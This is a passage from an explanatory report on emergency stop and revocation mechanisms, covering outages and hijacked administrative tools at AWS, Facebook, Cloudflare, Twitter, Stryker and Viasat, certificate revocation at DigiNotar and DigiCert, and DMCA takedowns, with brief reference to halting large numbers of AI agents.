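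Drills test staff as well as code. Facebook had long run "storm" exercises, taking a service, a data center or a whole region offline. It credits them with its smooth restart in 2021, though it had never simulated the loss of its entire backbone. More than 200 Cloudflare staff practiced using emergency access on April 7, 2026, the company reports. Google revised its emergency procedure after a power failure at a London data center in October 2026, and staff there now practice it twice per shift, according to Google Cloud.

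Another safeguard is to cap how much a single action can stop. During the AWS outage, a system that checked the health of network equipment wrongly marked healthy machines as faulty, and automatic failover took them out of service. Engineers restored customers' capacity by turning the failover off. AWS is now adding a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity one load balancer, a device that distributes traffic among servers, can remove through failover. A similar limit on Facebook's DNS servers could have kept some of them reachable, though this would have helped visitors little while the backbone was down. But a limit set too low will block a necessary large stop, so somebody needs the power to override it.

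Restarting needs its own plan, because systems often place more load on one another when they return than in normal use. AWS restored the database's addresses at 2:25 a.m., but customers could not launch new virtual servers normally until 1:50 p.m. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them and tried to renew them all at once. So many renewals were needed that they expired before the software could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They cut back incoming work and selectively restarted parts of the system until it caught up.

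Facebook's engineers also feared that a sudden return to normal power use could damage anything from the power systems to the caches, because its data centers had been using tens of megawatts less than usual during the outage.

A million halted agents could cause similar trouble if they all reconnected to the same model providers and databases at once. An operator can usually restart them gradually, even if it had to halt them instantly. The risk of overload is another reason to stage the halt when a mistake is likely, because a false stop that reaches 10,000 agents is much easier to reverse than one that reaches all million. If restart problems meant that stopping all million agents did ten times as much harm per agent, the threshold in the model would fall from 1.4 percent to about 0.14 percent.

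### Independent stop channels

Facebook's engineers had a backup network, but it failed when they needed it. A backup channel is useful in an emergency only if it doesn't rely on anything the same accident could break, including the network, login system, address lookup and power supply.

Companies often discover these dependencies only during an outage. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of those products can keep staff from repairing them. Its customers had a similar problem in November 2025, when Turnstile, a Cloudflare service that distinguishes people from bots, failed. The dashboard's login page used Turnstile, so customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings. The company has since built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services.

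A backup can fail along with the main system if both rely on the same sensors and software. The London data center had a main and a standby controller for its emergency generators. In October 2026, one of its two power feeds failed while the other was disconnected for repairs. The disconnected cable was still live on the utility's side of the open breaker, and both controllers read that voltage through the same sensors. Because they also ran the same program, both registered the building as having power, and neither started the generators. The servers ran on batteries for a few minutes and then lost power.

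The AWS fault began in a similar arrangement. Three copies of a program, each in a separate group of data centers, updated the database's addresses. All three wrote to the same record, although AWS calls them fully independent. One copy ran late and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another then deleted the old set as out of date, leaving the record empty.

An independent halt channel for AI agents would need different software as well as separate equipment, and it should not take its instructions from the same database as the main channel. It could be as simple as a person at the data center cutting power to a rack of servers. This works without a network, but it is slow, halts everything on the rack and does not reach agents running elsewhere.

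Each extra channel also gives an intruder another way in. Before Code Orange, Cloudflare let only a handful of people use its emergency access, which reduced the risk of misuse but slowed the response when the network failed. It has since given more people that access, so there are more accounts an attacker could steal.

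## Administrative tools taken over by attackers or misused by staff

Besides emergency access, companies give their staff tools to reset customers' passwords or erase stolen laptops remotely. The same tools can lock out many people or disable their devices, so anyone who can log in to them is effectively a stop authority. Attackers took over such tools at the social network Twitter (now X) in 2020, the satellite company Viasat in 2022 and the medical equipment maker Stryker in 2026. Employees have also misused such tools.

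### Twitter's support tools

On July 14 and 15, 2020, callers claiming to be from Twitter's IT department phoned employees and said they were following up on problems with the VPN, the secure connection staff used to reach the company's network from home. The story was plausible because many companies had moved to remote work that spring and were having such problems. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates several cryptocurrency firms caught up in the attack, investigated it, and CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* summarizes the findings.

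The callers directed employees to a copy of the VPN login page at a similar web address. When an employee typed a password into the copy, the attackers entered it on the real page. Twitter then asked the employee to confirm the login, and some did. Four employees gave up their credentials this way, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial Services' Report* (Cooley, 2020). The first employee could not use the account tools, but the attackers used that login to search Twitter's internal website for people who could, and called them next.

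In July 2020, attackers used Twitter's administrative tools to reset the passwords on accounts and log in as their owners. They targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of seven, according to Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020). They began with short usernames, which collectors buy and sell. On the afternoon of July 15, they started using the accounts of celebrities such as Barack Obama and Elon Musk to promise to double any bitcoin people sent, and victims lost about $118,000.

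The attackers could have done far more damage. The department's report cited the 2013 hijacking of the Associated Press's Twitter account, in which the hijackers posted false tweets about an attack on the White House and the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value within moments.

### Silencing the verified accounts

Soon after discovering the attack, Twitter centrally blocked many accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords. These included verified accounts, whose blue check mark showed that Twitter had confirmed the owner's identity. Engadget's *Twitter temporarily disabled tweets from verified accounts* (2020) pointed out that such accounts typically belonged to emergency services, transit alert systems and government agencies as well as celebrities.

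Twitter's response to the hack also blocked tweets from the National Weather Service office in Lincoln, Illinois, whose account the attackers had not touched. WGLT's *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare* reports that the account sent no original tweets between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m., while tornado warnings were in effect. Chris Miller, a meteorologist at the office, told The Daily Beast during the storm that nobody had given him an explanation. The Weather Service's Atlanta office could not send its automated warnings either, Fox News reports.

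The Lincoln office partly got around the block by retweeting another Weather Service account, which verified accounts could still do. It also kept publishing on its website and Facebook. The people most at risk were those who relied on Twitter alone, and Miller told WGLT that "the best preparedness plans do NOT have a single point of failure."

Twitter had a reason to act broadly, because the attackers could take over more accounts for as long as they had the tools. Twitter did not cut off the stolen credentials until 8:41 p.m., more than six hours after the celebrity tweets began. But a check mark is not evidence that an account has been hijacked. Twitter also locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed, which is better evidence because the attackers were resetting passwords. This still locked out people who had changed their own passwords, and some of them could not get back in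 two days later.

If Twitter had prepared a list of emergency accounts, it could have exempted the Weather Service. But the attackers might then have hijacked an exempt account and sent a false tornado warning, so those accounts would have needed stronger protection beforehand.

Twitter also restricted its own employees' access to the tools. Two weeks later, it was still warning of slower responses to reported tweets and account support requests. Restricting a tool to keep attackers out can therefore leave harmful material up, because the staff who remove it need the tool too.

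### Employees with the same access

Two former employees said that more than 1,000 Twitter employees and contractors could use the company's administrative tools in early 2020 (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020, *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid*). Twitter declined to comment on the number. An unnamed whistleblower later put it at about 4,000 (IAPP, 2023, *New claims allege more Twitter privacy issues*). Deception is hard to prevent even with 1,000 users. If each had only a 0.1 percent chance of falling for a scam call, the chance that at least one would is about 63 percent.

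Staff can also misuse their access without any outsider deceiving them. Menn and colleagues report that a rogue employee briefly deleted President Donald Trump's Twitter account. Twitter then let only a much smaller group access national leaders' accounts, which may explain why the 2020 attackers hijacked Joe Biden's account but not Trump's. Prosecutors accused another employee of searching user records for the Saudi government. Since at least 2017, researchers had also seen people on criminal forums boast of cooperative contacts inside Twitter.

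Former Twitter security employees told Claims Journal (2020) that managers had often delayed security upgrades in favor of consumer products. The company had also been without a chief information security officer since December 2019.

### Stryker's remote wipe

Stryker, a Michigan-based surgical equipment maker with more than 53,000 employees, used Microsoft Intune, a console for managing employees' computers and phones. Intune can erase a device remotely to protect its data after a theft. On March 11, 2026, attackers used it to wipe thousands of the company's devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that day that many employees could not work and that the company had sent them home.

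The official documents leave much of this unexplained. Stryker's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on the day of the attack, mentions a "global disruption to the Company's Microsoft environment" but not wiping or the number of devices affected. A week later, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, cited the attack in a warning about the misuse of legitimate device-management software but did not explain how the attackers got in.

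TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays the most specific account, which an unnamed source gave to the news site BleepingComputer. According to the source, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new account with the highest level of privilege, and then wiped almost 80,000 devices within hours. Handala, a group that several news outlets link to Iran, claimed responsibility and said it had erased more than 200,000 systems and stolen 50 terabytes of data. TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of the theft. The figure of 80,000 is more credible than Handala's, but it comes from a single anonymous source.

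Stryker had to correct its early statements, including one that it had found no malware. On March 23, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands that hid their activity, though the file could not spread. Stryker added in a filing the same day that the disruption had gone beyond its Microsoft systems.

The attack interrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Shipping delays forced some operations that needed personalized implants to be rescheduled, and Britain's National Health Service set up an interim ordering system. MassDevice reports that Stryker said on April 9, about four weeks after the attack, that its manufacturing network was fully operational. The attack materially affected Stryker's first-quarter results, but the company did not expect a material effect on its full-year forecast.

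Stryker's medical devices kept working because they did not depend on its corporate network. But the company said some hospitals and software vendors may have paused data transmissions through its LIFENET system, which was operating normally. Outsiders could not easily tell which of Stryker's systems were safe, so concern about one system may have led them to stop using another that still worked.

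### Viasat's modems

Attackers broke into Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network in February 2022, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network from which staff managed customers' modems. They then sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to connect. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* describes modems across much of Europe dropping off the network over about 45 minutes. US officials blamed Russian military hackers, according to a news report listed in Steinbrecher's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*.

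The attack disabled most of the modems that had been active in Ukraine and affected several thousand customers there, but most of the affected customers were elsewhere in Europe. Via Satellite's *Viasat Details KA-SAT Cyberattack That Affected Thousands of Modems in Ukraine* (2022) reports that they numbered in the tens of thousands. The modems that went offline together were all in one consumer section of the network. Government customers whom Viasat managed directly were unaffected, so the way Viasat had divided its network helped determine how far the damage spread.

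A factory update could restore the modems, but they could no longer connect to the network to receive a repair. Viasat and its supplier Skylogic instead shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors because that was the fastest way to get customers back online, according to iTnews' *Misconfigured VPN behind destructive Viasat attack*. The command took minutes to send, but as with CrowdStrike's faulty file, people had to fix the damage one device at a time.

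### Protecting the login and limiting the command

A login is phishing-resistant if a fake website cannot capture and reuse it. A physical security key, for example, gives a response tied to the genuine web address, so the login fails if an attacker relays that response through a copy of the site, according to longform.social. Phishing-resistant logins would have defeated the fake page used in the Twitter attack. They might have protected Stryker, depending on how the attackers obtained the administrator's account. They would not have fixed Viasat's misconfigured device, and they do not stop employees from misusing their own accounts.

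A second defense is to require another person's approval for the most dangerous actions. In the Twitter attack, a similar check blocked most of the attackers' requests for account data. Twitter's staff had a policy of following up on such requests by hand, and they refused 52 of the 59. The department concluded that requiring a second employee to verify high-level actions could have stopped the account takeovers as well. Former Twitter engineer John Adams suggested such a rule for every account with more than 10,000 followers. It would also have made it harder for one employee to delete Trump's account.

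After the Stryker attack, CISA urged organizations to require a second administrator's approval for device wipes and other high-impact changes. It also recommended using phishing-resistant logins and giving each administrator only the permissions the job requires. Health-ISAC, which shares security information among health companies, went further on permissions in its *Best Practices* (2026) and advised removing the bulk-wipe power from everyday administrator roles.

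Intune could already require a second administrator to approve wipes before the attack, according to Petri's *Microsoft Intune Expands Policy Approvals and Analytics for Stronger Device Governance*. If the anonymous account is right, either Stryker had not turned the feature on or the attackers got around it, perhaps by controlling both administrators' accounts. An intruder who can create a second administrator may be able to approve his own request, so the system must prevent administrators from appointing their own approvers. Van der Woude's *Preventing accidental device wipe with multiple administrative approval in Microsoft Intune* shows that Intune does require a second administrator to approve the approval rule itself.

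A cap on bulk actions limits the damage even when every login and approval check has failed. If a company with 80,000 devices replaces or loses 2 percent of them a year, it needs to wipe 1,600 a year, or about six per working day. A cap of 50 wipes an hour would hardly ever delay that routine work. If the company took three hours to notice an attack, the attacker could wipe 150 devices rather than all 80,000. The cap has to cover the whole company, because an intruder who can create accounts could otherwise get a new allowance with each one.

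Caps would have helped far less at Twitter, where the attackers tweeted from only 45 accounts, and not at all when the employee deleted Trump's account, because a few accounts can matter more than thousands of others. Viasat might have benefited more, because its attackers had to reach many modems to have much effect. But a network operator sometimes needs to update every modem, so it would need a higher limit or a staged rollout for routine work.

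Some commands can also be delayed. A technician can lock a stolen laptop immediately and schedule the wipe for the next day, with a notice to every administrator so that someone has time to cancel a malicious wipe. But the attackers may have locked the administrators out. Stryker said its teams had to "regain access" as well as remove the intruder, so the power to cancel should not depend on accounts an intruder is likely to seize. A delay would have helped little against the Twitter scam, because each tweet did its harm soon after it appeared.

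Separate logging, which stores records of administrators' actions where the administrators cannot alter them, would not have blocked any of these attacks by itself. Logs help investigators, but they prevent harm only if somebody reviews them constantly or they set off alarms, as Menn and colleagues note. Logs matter most when intruders try to hide, as those at Stryker did. At Twitter, the first warning came from employees who reported the suspicious phone calls.

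### What approval costs in an emergency

A rule that slows an attacker also slows staff. Suppose four administrators can order a wipe. Each has a 5 percent chance of giving up a login during an attack and an 80 percent chance of being reachable in time during a real emergency. If these chances are independent, adding a second approver or more administrators has the following effects.

| Rule | Chance attackers gain the power | Chance staff cannot act in time |
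|---|---|---|
| Any one of four can act alone | 18.5% | 0.2% |
| Any two of four must agree | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Any two of eight must agree | 5.7% | 0.01% |

With four administrators, a second approver makes a successful attack about 13 times less likely. It also makes it about 17 times more likely that staff cannot act when they need to. Enlarging the group to eight nearly eliminates the second problem but gives back part of the security. (Cryptography can enforce the same kind of rule by dividing a key among several holders.)

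The independence assumption understates the risk of both compromise and unavailability. The attackers who called Twitter employees used the same story on several of them, so one success made another more likely. Administrators also tend to be unreachable at the same time, such as on a holiday or during an outage that takes down the company's messaging system.

Approval takes time even when approvers can be reached. On a discussion page run by Microsoft (2026), an administrator complained that Intune did not alert approvers to a wipe request, so the requester had to contact them separately. The administrator also noted that the approval rules did not cover another kind of reset that could do as much damage if used in bulk. Microsoft replied that it was looking into notifications.

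Such a wait is harmless when an employee leaves a phone in a taxi, but not when it delays removing an intruder. If attackers wiped 80,000 devices over four hours, they would wipe about 333 a minute. If staff had to wait ten minutes for approval before disabling the attackers' account, the attackers would wipe more than 3,300 devices in that time.

People can also approve requests without examining them, as some Twitter employees did when they confirmed logins that the attackers had started. An approver who sees dozens of routine requests a day may approve a malicious one the same way. Requiring approval only for rare and destructive actions makes each request more noticeable and delays ordinary work less.

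An organization could let one administrator suspend an account or lock a device immediately, but require a second administrator to approve erasing the device. A mistaken suspension can still do harm, as it did in Illinois, but Twitter restored the Weather Service's account the same evening, while Stryker needed about four weeks to recover from the wipe.

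## Revoking web certificates, and what happens when the issuer is compromised

A provider can suspend an account on its own systems, but the issuer of a web certificate depends on millions of browsers and other programs to enforce a revocation.

### Certificates and status checks

A certificate is a small file that links a website's name to a cryptographic key. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The user can then be confident that the browser has reached the real bank and that nobody in between can read the traffic. A certificate authority, which may be a company or a nonprofit, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. Every browser or operating system comes with a list of the authorities it accepts. Any authority on the list can normally issue a certificate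 for any site, so a small Dutch company could issue one for Google.

If someone steals the private key, or the authority finds it made a mistake, the authority can revoke the certificate. It can publish a revocation list, a signed file of the serial numbers it has canceled, and can also run a live status service using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser sends the service a serial number and receives a signed answer of "good," "revoked" or "unknown." Live answers can be fresher than a list, but they make every connection depend on the authority's server. These servers had a reputation for being overloaded and unstable, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

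Browser makers can take the more drastic step of removing an authority from their lists of trusted authorities, which has much the same effect as revoking every certificate it ever issued.

### The DigiNotar break-in

An intruder entered the web servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on June 17, 2011. On July 1 the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates, and on July 10 produced the first forged one. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, identified 531 forged certificates, carrying names such as Google, Facebook and the CIA.

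DigiNotar's staff discovered the break-in on July 19, after restoring a routine test that compared issued certificates with office records. They revoked the forgeries they could find, believed they had contained the problem and did not disclose the break-in. One certificate they missed was valid for every address ending in google.com.

From August 4, attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from people trying to reach Google, who arrived at a fake site instead. The attackers probably did this by corrupting the address lookups that direct browsers to Google. The victims' browsers checked the certificate with DigiNotar's status server, which returned "good" 654,313 times to 298,140 internet addresses, about 95 percent of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people may share an address and some old browsers didn't make this check. The attackers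 could probably read victims' email and use it to reset their passwords on other sites.

The status server followed the standard by checking for serial numbers that DigiNotar had revoked, but DigiNotar could not revoke a certificate it did not know about. The forgery was discovered only because Google's Chrome browser had an extra check for Google's own certificates. On August 28 a Gmail user in Iran posted Chrome's warning on a support forum, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By September 1 DigiNotar had changed the server to treat any serial number missing from its records as revoked.

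DigiNotar's issuing software may have been able to create a forgery with the same serial number and dates as a genuine certificate. The intruder had full control of the servers and had tampered with the logs stored on them, so a clean log was not evidence that no forgeries had been issued. Since nobody could make a complete list of the forgeries or tell which certificates were genuine, the only safe course was to reject everything from DigiNotar.

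### The cost of distrusting everything

DigiNotar also issued certificates for a Dutch government scheme that supported services such as vehicle registration and the system citizens used to log in. According to Securelist, a security company's blog, none of the known forgeries were issued under that scheme. But on September 2 Fox-IT found that the intruder had breached the server that managed the scheme's certificates. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day. Most browser makers that had not already done so then did the same.

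Securelist reported that many government services became unavailable. The justice minister warned that pen, paper and fax were the only secure way to communicate with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyber-attack in Europe highlights Internet risks* (2011). The government audit *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012) found that officials had not known how many DigiNotar certificates each agency held or what it used them for, and had to find out during the crisis.

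eWeek reported that Microsoft, at the Dutch government's request, waited a week before sending Dutch computers the update that blocked DigiNotar. The delay gave agencies time to replace their certificates but left Dutch users exposed to any remaining forgeries. It was probably worth the risk, because almost all the known interception was in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt on September 20, but the tax administration kept some of its certificates even after November 1, with extra precautions. Dirkx concluded that the affair did not seriously disrupt services in the end.

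### Forging certificates and canceling valid ones

The DigiNotar intruder issued certificates that let impostors pose as real sites, but someone who controls an authority can also revoke the certificates of honest sites. DigiNotar's servers automatically signed revocation lists with the same keys that signed certificates, so an intruder able to use those keys could presumably have added genuine certificates to a list. This intruder seems to have wanted to spy on people, which works best if nobody notices anything wrong.

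An attacker with a forged certificate must also redirect the victims' traffic, and the deception can last until somebody happens to notice, as the Gmail user did. A false revocation can affect every browser that checks for revocations, without any redirection, and the site's owner will hear about it quickly. The owner can then get a certificate from another authority, but the site may be unreachable for many visitors until the new certificate is installed.

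An authority can limit the damage from a stolen key by using separate keys to sign certificates and OCSP status answers. A thief with only the status key could report valid certificates as revoked or revoked ones as good, but could not create new ones. The authority can also split control of a single key among several people, as is done with the root key of the internet's domain name system.

### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

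A certificate authority can revoke thousands of working certificates even when no one has broken into its systems. On July 29, 2024, the US company DigiCert told customers that it would revoke their certificates within 24 hours because it had checked their web addresses incorrectly. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers*.

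The error was a missing underscore. Customers could prove they controlled a web address by adding a random value from DigiCert to the address's records. In one version of this test, the value became part of a new address and needed an underscore in front so that it could never match an ordinary address. After DigiCert reorganized its software in 2019, one path through the new system neither added the underscore nor checked for it. DigiCert (2024) called the odds of an accidental match "practically negligible," which is fair, because a value of at least 150 random bits gives odds of about one in 10<sup>45</sup>.

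A user could deliberately create a match on services that let people choose their own names under a shared address. The user would request a certificate for the shared address, then register DigiCert's random value as a username to pass the test. The underscore helps prevent this because such services seldom allow one in a name.

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards, requires an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning that it should not have relied on a domain check. DigiCert took several weeks to find the fault in its domain checks after an outsider first asked about it, but its customers then had one day to replace their certificates.

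Alegeus, a DigiCert customer that runs employee benefits portals, sued DigiCert for breach of contract in Utah. heise online's *DigiCert* reports that Alegeus won a delay of up to seven days. The court order arrived before the 24 hours ran out. Operators of critical infrastructure also told DigiCert that they could not replace all their certificates in time without interrupting services. CISA (2024) warned the public of possible disruptions.

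DigiCert consulted the browser makers. Chrome's staff replied that they had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. DigiCert then extended its deadline to 120 hours. According to the company's public incident report, *DigiCert* (Rowley, 2024), it meant to give the extra time only to customers in exceptional circumstances, but so many claimed to qualify that its staff could not review them all. On August 1 it gave the extension to everyone who had not finished. By August 3, when it revoked the last of the website certificates, it had settled its dispute with Alegeus.

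### Weighing a strict deadline

Strict deadlines exist partly because authorities have good reason to play down their own mistakes and their customers have good reason to ask for more time. If one authority grants delays, its competitors will lose business unless they do too. Browser makers can punish authorities that revoke certificates late. About a month before DigiCert's error came to light, Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, and many of Entrust's failures involved late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

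Court orders threaten that discipline, because a judge can issue one before hearing the other side and a browser maker can hardly punish an authority for obeying it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a presentation to members, called this "an existential threat." One critic of DigiCert suggested that authorities revoke first and notify customers afterward, which would prevent customers from going to court beforehand but also leave them no time to prepare.

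The opposing argument is that revoking certificates can do more harm than the error that prompted it. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the affected certificates had gone to an impostor. Revoking all 83,267 on time would have stopped about eight impostors and could have cut off more than 83,000 legitimate certificates whose owners had not yet replaced them. A 24-hour limit is hard to defend for a missing underscore, but it makes sense when a thief has a site's key, because that certificate is known to be in the wrong hands.

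Letting DigiCert decide during the crisis who deserved more time did not work. The forum could instead agree in advance which faults allow a longer deadline, so that neither the authority nor its customers decide whether their own case qualifies. A member of Chrome's team suggested instead that customers pass several independent domain checks at the outset. If one check later proves faulty, the others might justify keeping the certificate.

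Much of the conflict would disappear if customers could replace certificates quickly. According to Rowley's report, most affected customers still did not use automation. Many missed the notice, and some thought the email was a phishing attempt. Even some with automated systems could not replace their certificates within a day.

### Apple's slow server

The effect of a revocation also depends on what a device does when it cannot check a certificate's status. Apple uses certificates to identify the developers of Mac apps, and it can revoke a developer's certificate to stop malware from opening. According to SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?*, Apple aims to block such software on nearly every Mac within minutes. When a user opens an app, the Mac may check with Apple's OCSP server whether the certificate is still valid.

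On November 12, 2020, Apple released a new version of its operating system, and the status server slowed down. For Mac users, including many who had not installed the new version, apps took minutes to open or would not open at all. The Mac Observer's *Was Your Mac Slow on Thursday?* (2020) put the disruption at about an hour, while The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) put it at several hours.

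The check was supposed to fail open, meaning that the app would open anyway if the Mac was offline or could not reach the server. But the server was still reachable, so Macs kept waiting for it. Users found that apps opened normally if they disconnected from the internet or blocked the connection to the server, as developers reported in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020). Apple's engineers had not allowed for a late answer. A short time limit, after which the Mac would open the app anyway, would have avoided most of the trouble.

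### Failing open, failing closed and waiting

The workaround that got Macs working again would also let an attacker run a revoked app. The problem is worse on the web, because an attacker with a forged certificate must already be interfering with the victim's traffic and can often block the status check too. A fail-open check might work on 99.9 percent of ordinary days and still never stop such an attacker. It still helps against attackers who cannot interfere with the network, such as a criminal who emails an infected app to strangers.

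Browsers have mostly chosen to accept a certificate when they can't check whether it has been revoked. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, notes that they often skip the check or give no clear warning when it fails.

A website could instead use a feature called OCSP Must-Staple. The site's server fetched a recent signed answer about the certificate's status and attached it to each connection, and browsers that supported the feature refused the connection if the answer was missing. An attacker could no longer get around the check by blocking it, but the site depended on a steady supply of answers. When the web host WordPress VIP (2025) stopped attaching these answers, it warned that browsers would reject certificates with this feature. It had first made sure that no active customer used one.

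A system can also keep running for a limited time after its last good answer. The table below compares the three policies, assuming devices normally check daily and an answer stays valid for seven days.

| If no answer arrives | Status server is down for six hours | Attacker blocks the check |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on (fail-open) | Nothing halts, but revoked items keep working | The stop never takes effect |
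| Halt at once (fail-closed) | Everything that needs a check halts | The revoked item halts, but an attacker can also halt valid ones |
| Carry on until the last answer expires | Nothing valid halts | The stop takes effect up to seven days late |

The third policy resembles Cloudflare's practice of keeping the last good configuration, except that it has an end date. A week's delay may be tolerable for an ordinary website but far too long for a program that can copy itself in minutes.

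The right waiting period also depends on how long outages last. With a one-hour waiting period, a six-hour outage of the status server halts everyone for about five hours. An attacker can cause a false stop by keeping the server down for only an hour.

### Letting certificates expire

The newest approach is to shorten the life of the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, switched off its OCSP service on August 6, 2025. The service had been handling about 340 billion requests a month (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). The main reason was privacy, because each request showed the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Fox-IT had used the same kind of record to count the victims in Iran. Let's Encrypt now publishes only revocation lists, which don't reveal who visits which site.

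In January 2026, Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents them as a way to rely less on revocation, which often fails to reach the people it should protect. A thief who steals a site's key halfway through the certificate's life can use it for 80 hours, compared with 45 days for a 90-day certificate. The CA/Browser Forum's 24-hour revocation rule exempts these short-lived certificates. After an error like DigiCert's, they would all expire within 160 hours without being revoked, not much later than the 120 hours DigiCert took to revoke its certificates.

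Most sites still use certificates that last longer than six days. Let's Encrypt's default is still 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, updated in July 2026. Let's Encrypt will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that starts on March 15, 2029. Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the six-day version the default.

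Short lifetimes would have helped against DigiNotar's intruder only if browsers had enforced them, because whoever controls a certificate authority can write any dates into a certificate. The forged Google certificate was valid for two years. If browsers had rejected certificates valid for more than 160 hours, it would have expired on July 17, more than two weeks before the mass interception began. Fox-IT found no trace of the intruder after July 24, and a certificate issued that day would have expired by July 31, though the intruder might have prepared some with later start dates. A 47-day limit would have helped much less, since the Google certificate would have lasted until August 26.

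### Renewal as a point of failure

A certificate expires without anyone sending a revocation message, so an attacker cannot keep it valid by cutting a connection. Expiry also fails closed, so a site that cannot renew its certificate goes down even if nothing else is wrong with it. This makes the renewal service a single point of failure for every site that has no other way to get a certificate.

How long sites can stay up during an outage at their certificate authority depends on when they renew. Suppose they all renew after two-thirds of a certificate's life. If the authority stops issuing, the first 90-day certificates expire after 30 days, the first 45-day certificates after 15 days, and the first six-day certificates after about 53 hours. By 160 hours, every site on six-day certificates is down. These sites also renew about 82 times a year, compared with six for sites on 90-day certificates,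 so the authority has to handle far more requests and would face a larger rush when it resumed issuing.

One advantage of frequent renewal over revocation is that it constantly tests the process for replacing certificates. A site that automatically replaces its certificate every few days can probably do so in an emergency, which many of DigiCert's customers could not. Let's Encrypt originally chose a 90-day certificate lifetime partly to encourage automation while still allowing people to renew by hand.

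An authority can also halt a site by refusing to renew its certificate, whether by its own choice, under a court order or because an intruder has taken control. The shorter the certificate's lifetime, the sooner the refusal takes effect. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so a website can switch to another, and a careful operator will set up a second one in advance. An AI agent whose access tokens come from a single company may have no other source for them.

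## False copyright takedown notices

Almost anyone can get a web page or video removed by sending a copyright complaint to the company that hosts it, whereas only the issuer can revoke a certificate. The sender does not have to break into a computer system or prove the claim. US law encourages the host to remove the material first and leave any dispute for later. This helps copyright owners act quickly against piracy, but it also helps impostors, extortionists and business rivals.

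### The procedure in section 512

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created the procedure, now section 512 of Title 17 of the US Code. Online services do not have to pay damages for their users' copyright infringement if they cooperate with copyright owners and meet certain other conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this a "grand bargain" between the two industries. Hosts do not have to monitor what their users post, so copyright owners must find the infringing copies themselves.

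A copyright owner who finds an infringing copy online can send the host a takedown notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the material to be removed, and include a signature and contact details. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate and that they believe in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The sender does not have to register the copyright first or attach evidence of owning it.

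The host must then remove the material "expeditiously" to keep its immunity. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* explains that the time allowed depends on the type and size of the service, and that large companies generally must act faster than small ones. Compliance is voluntary, but a host that ignores a valid notice may have to pay damages.

Next, the host must promptly tell the user who posted the material that it has been removed. A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, which the host forwards to the complainant. The host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports having sued the user. So even if the user replies the same day, a false notice can keep the material offline for two weeks or more. The host may restore it sooner, but then risks losing its protection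 if the complaint turns out to be valid.

The sender of a takedown notice swears under penalty of perjury only that they are acting for the copyright owner, not that the material infringes the copyright. To contest the removal, the user must swear to a good-faith belief that it was a mistake, provide a name, address and telephone number, and agree to be sued in a US federal court.

Under subsection 512(f), anyone who knowingly makes an important false statement in either kind of notice is liable for the damage caused when a host relies on it. That damage can include the other side's legal fees.

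### Why hosts remove first

Section 512 also protects a host from liability to a user whose material it removes in good faith, even if the material proves to be lawful, as long as the host follows the counter-notice procedure.

Suppose a host earns $20 a year from a page. If it ignores a valid notice, it has a 1 percent chance of losing a lawsuit that would cost it $100,000, so the expected cost is $1,000. Removing the page costs $20 whether the notice is valid or false. The host is better off keeping the page only if it is more than 98 percent sure the notice is false.

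Suppose a false removal costs the page's owner $2,000, and leaving a real infringement up costs the copyright holder $1,000. If only their losses counted, the host should keep the page whenever the chance that the notice is false exceeds one in three. When that chance is between one in three and 98 percent, the host saves money by removing the page, even though leaving it up would do less harm.

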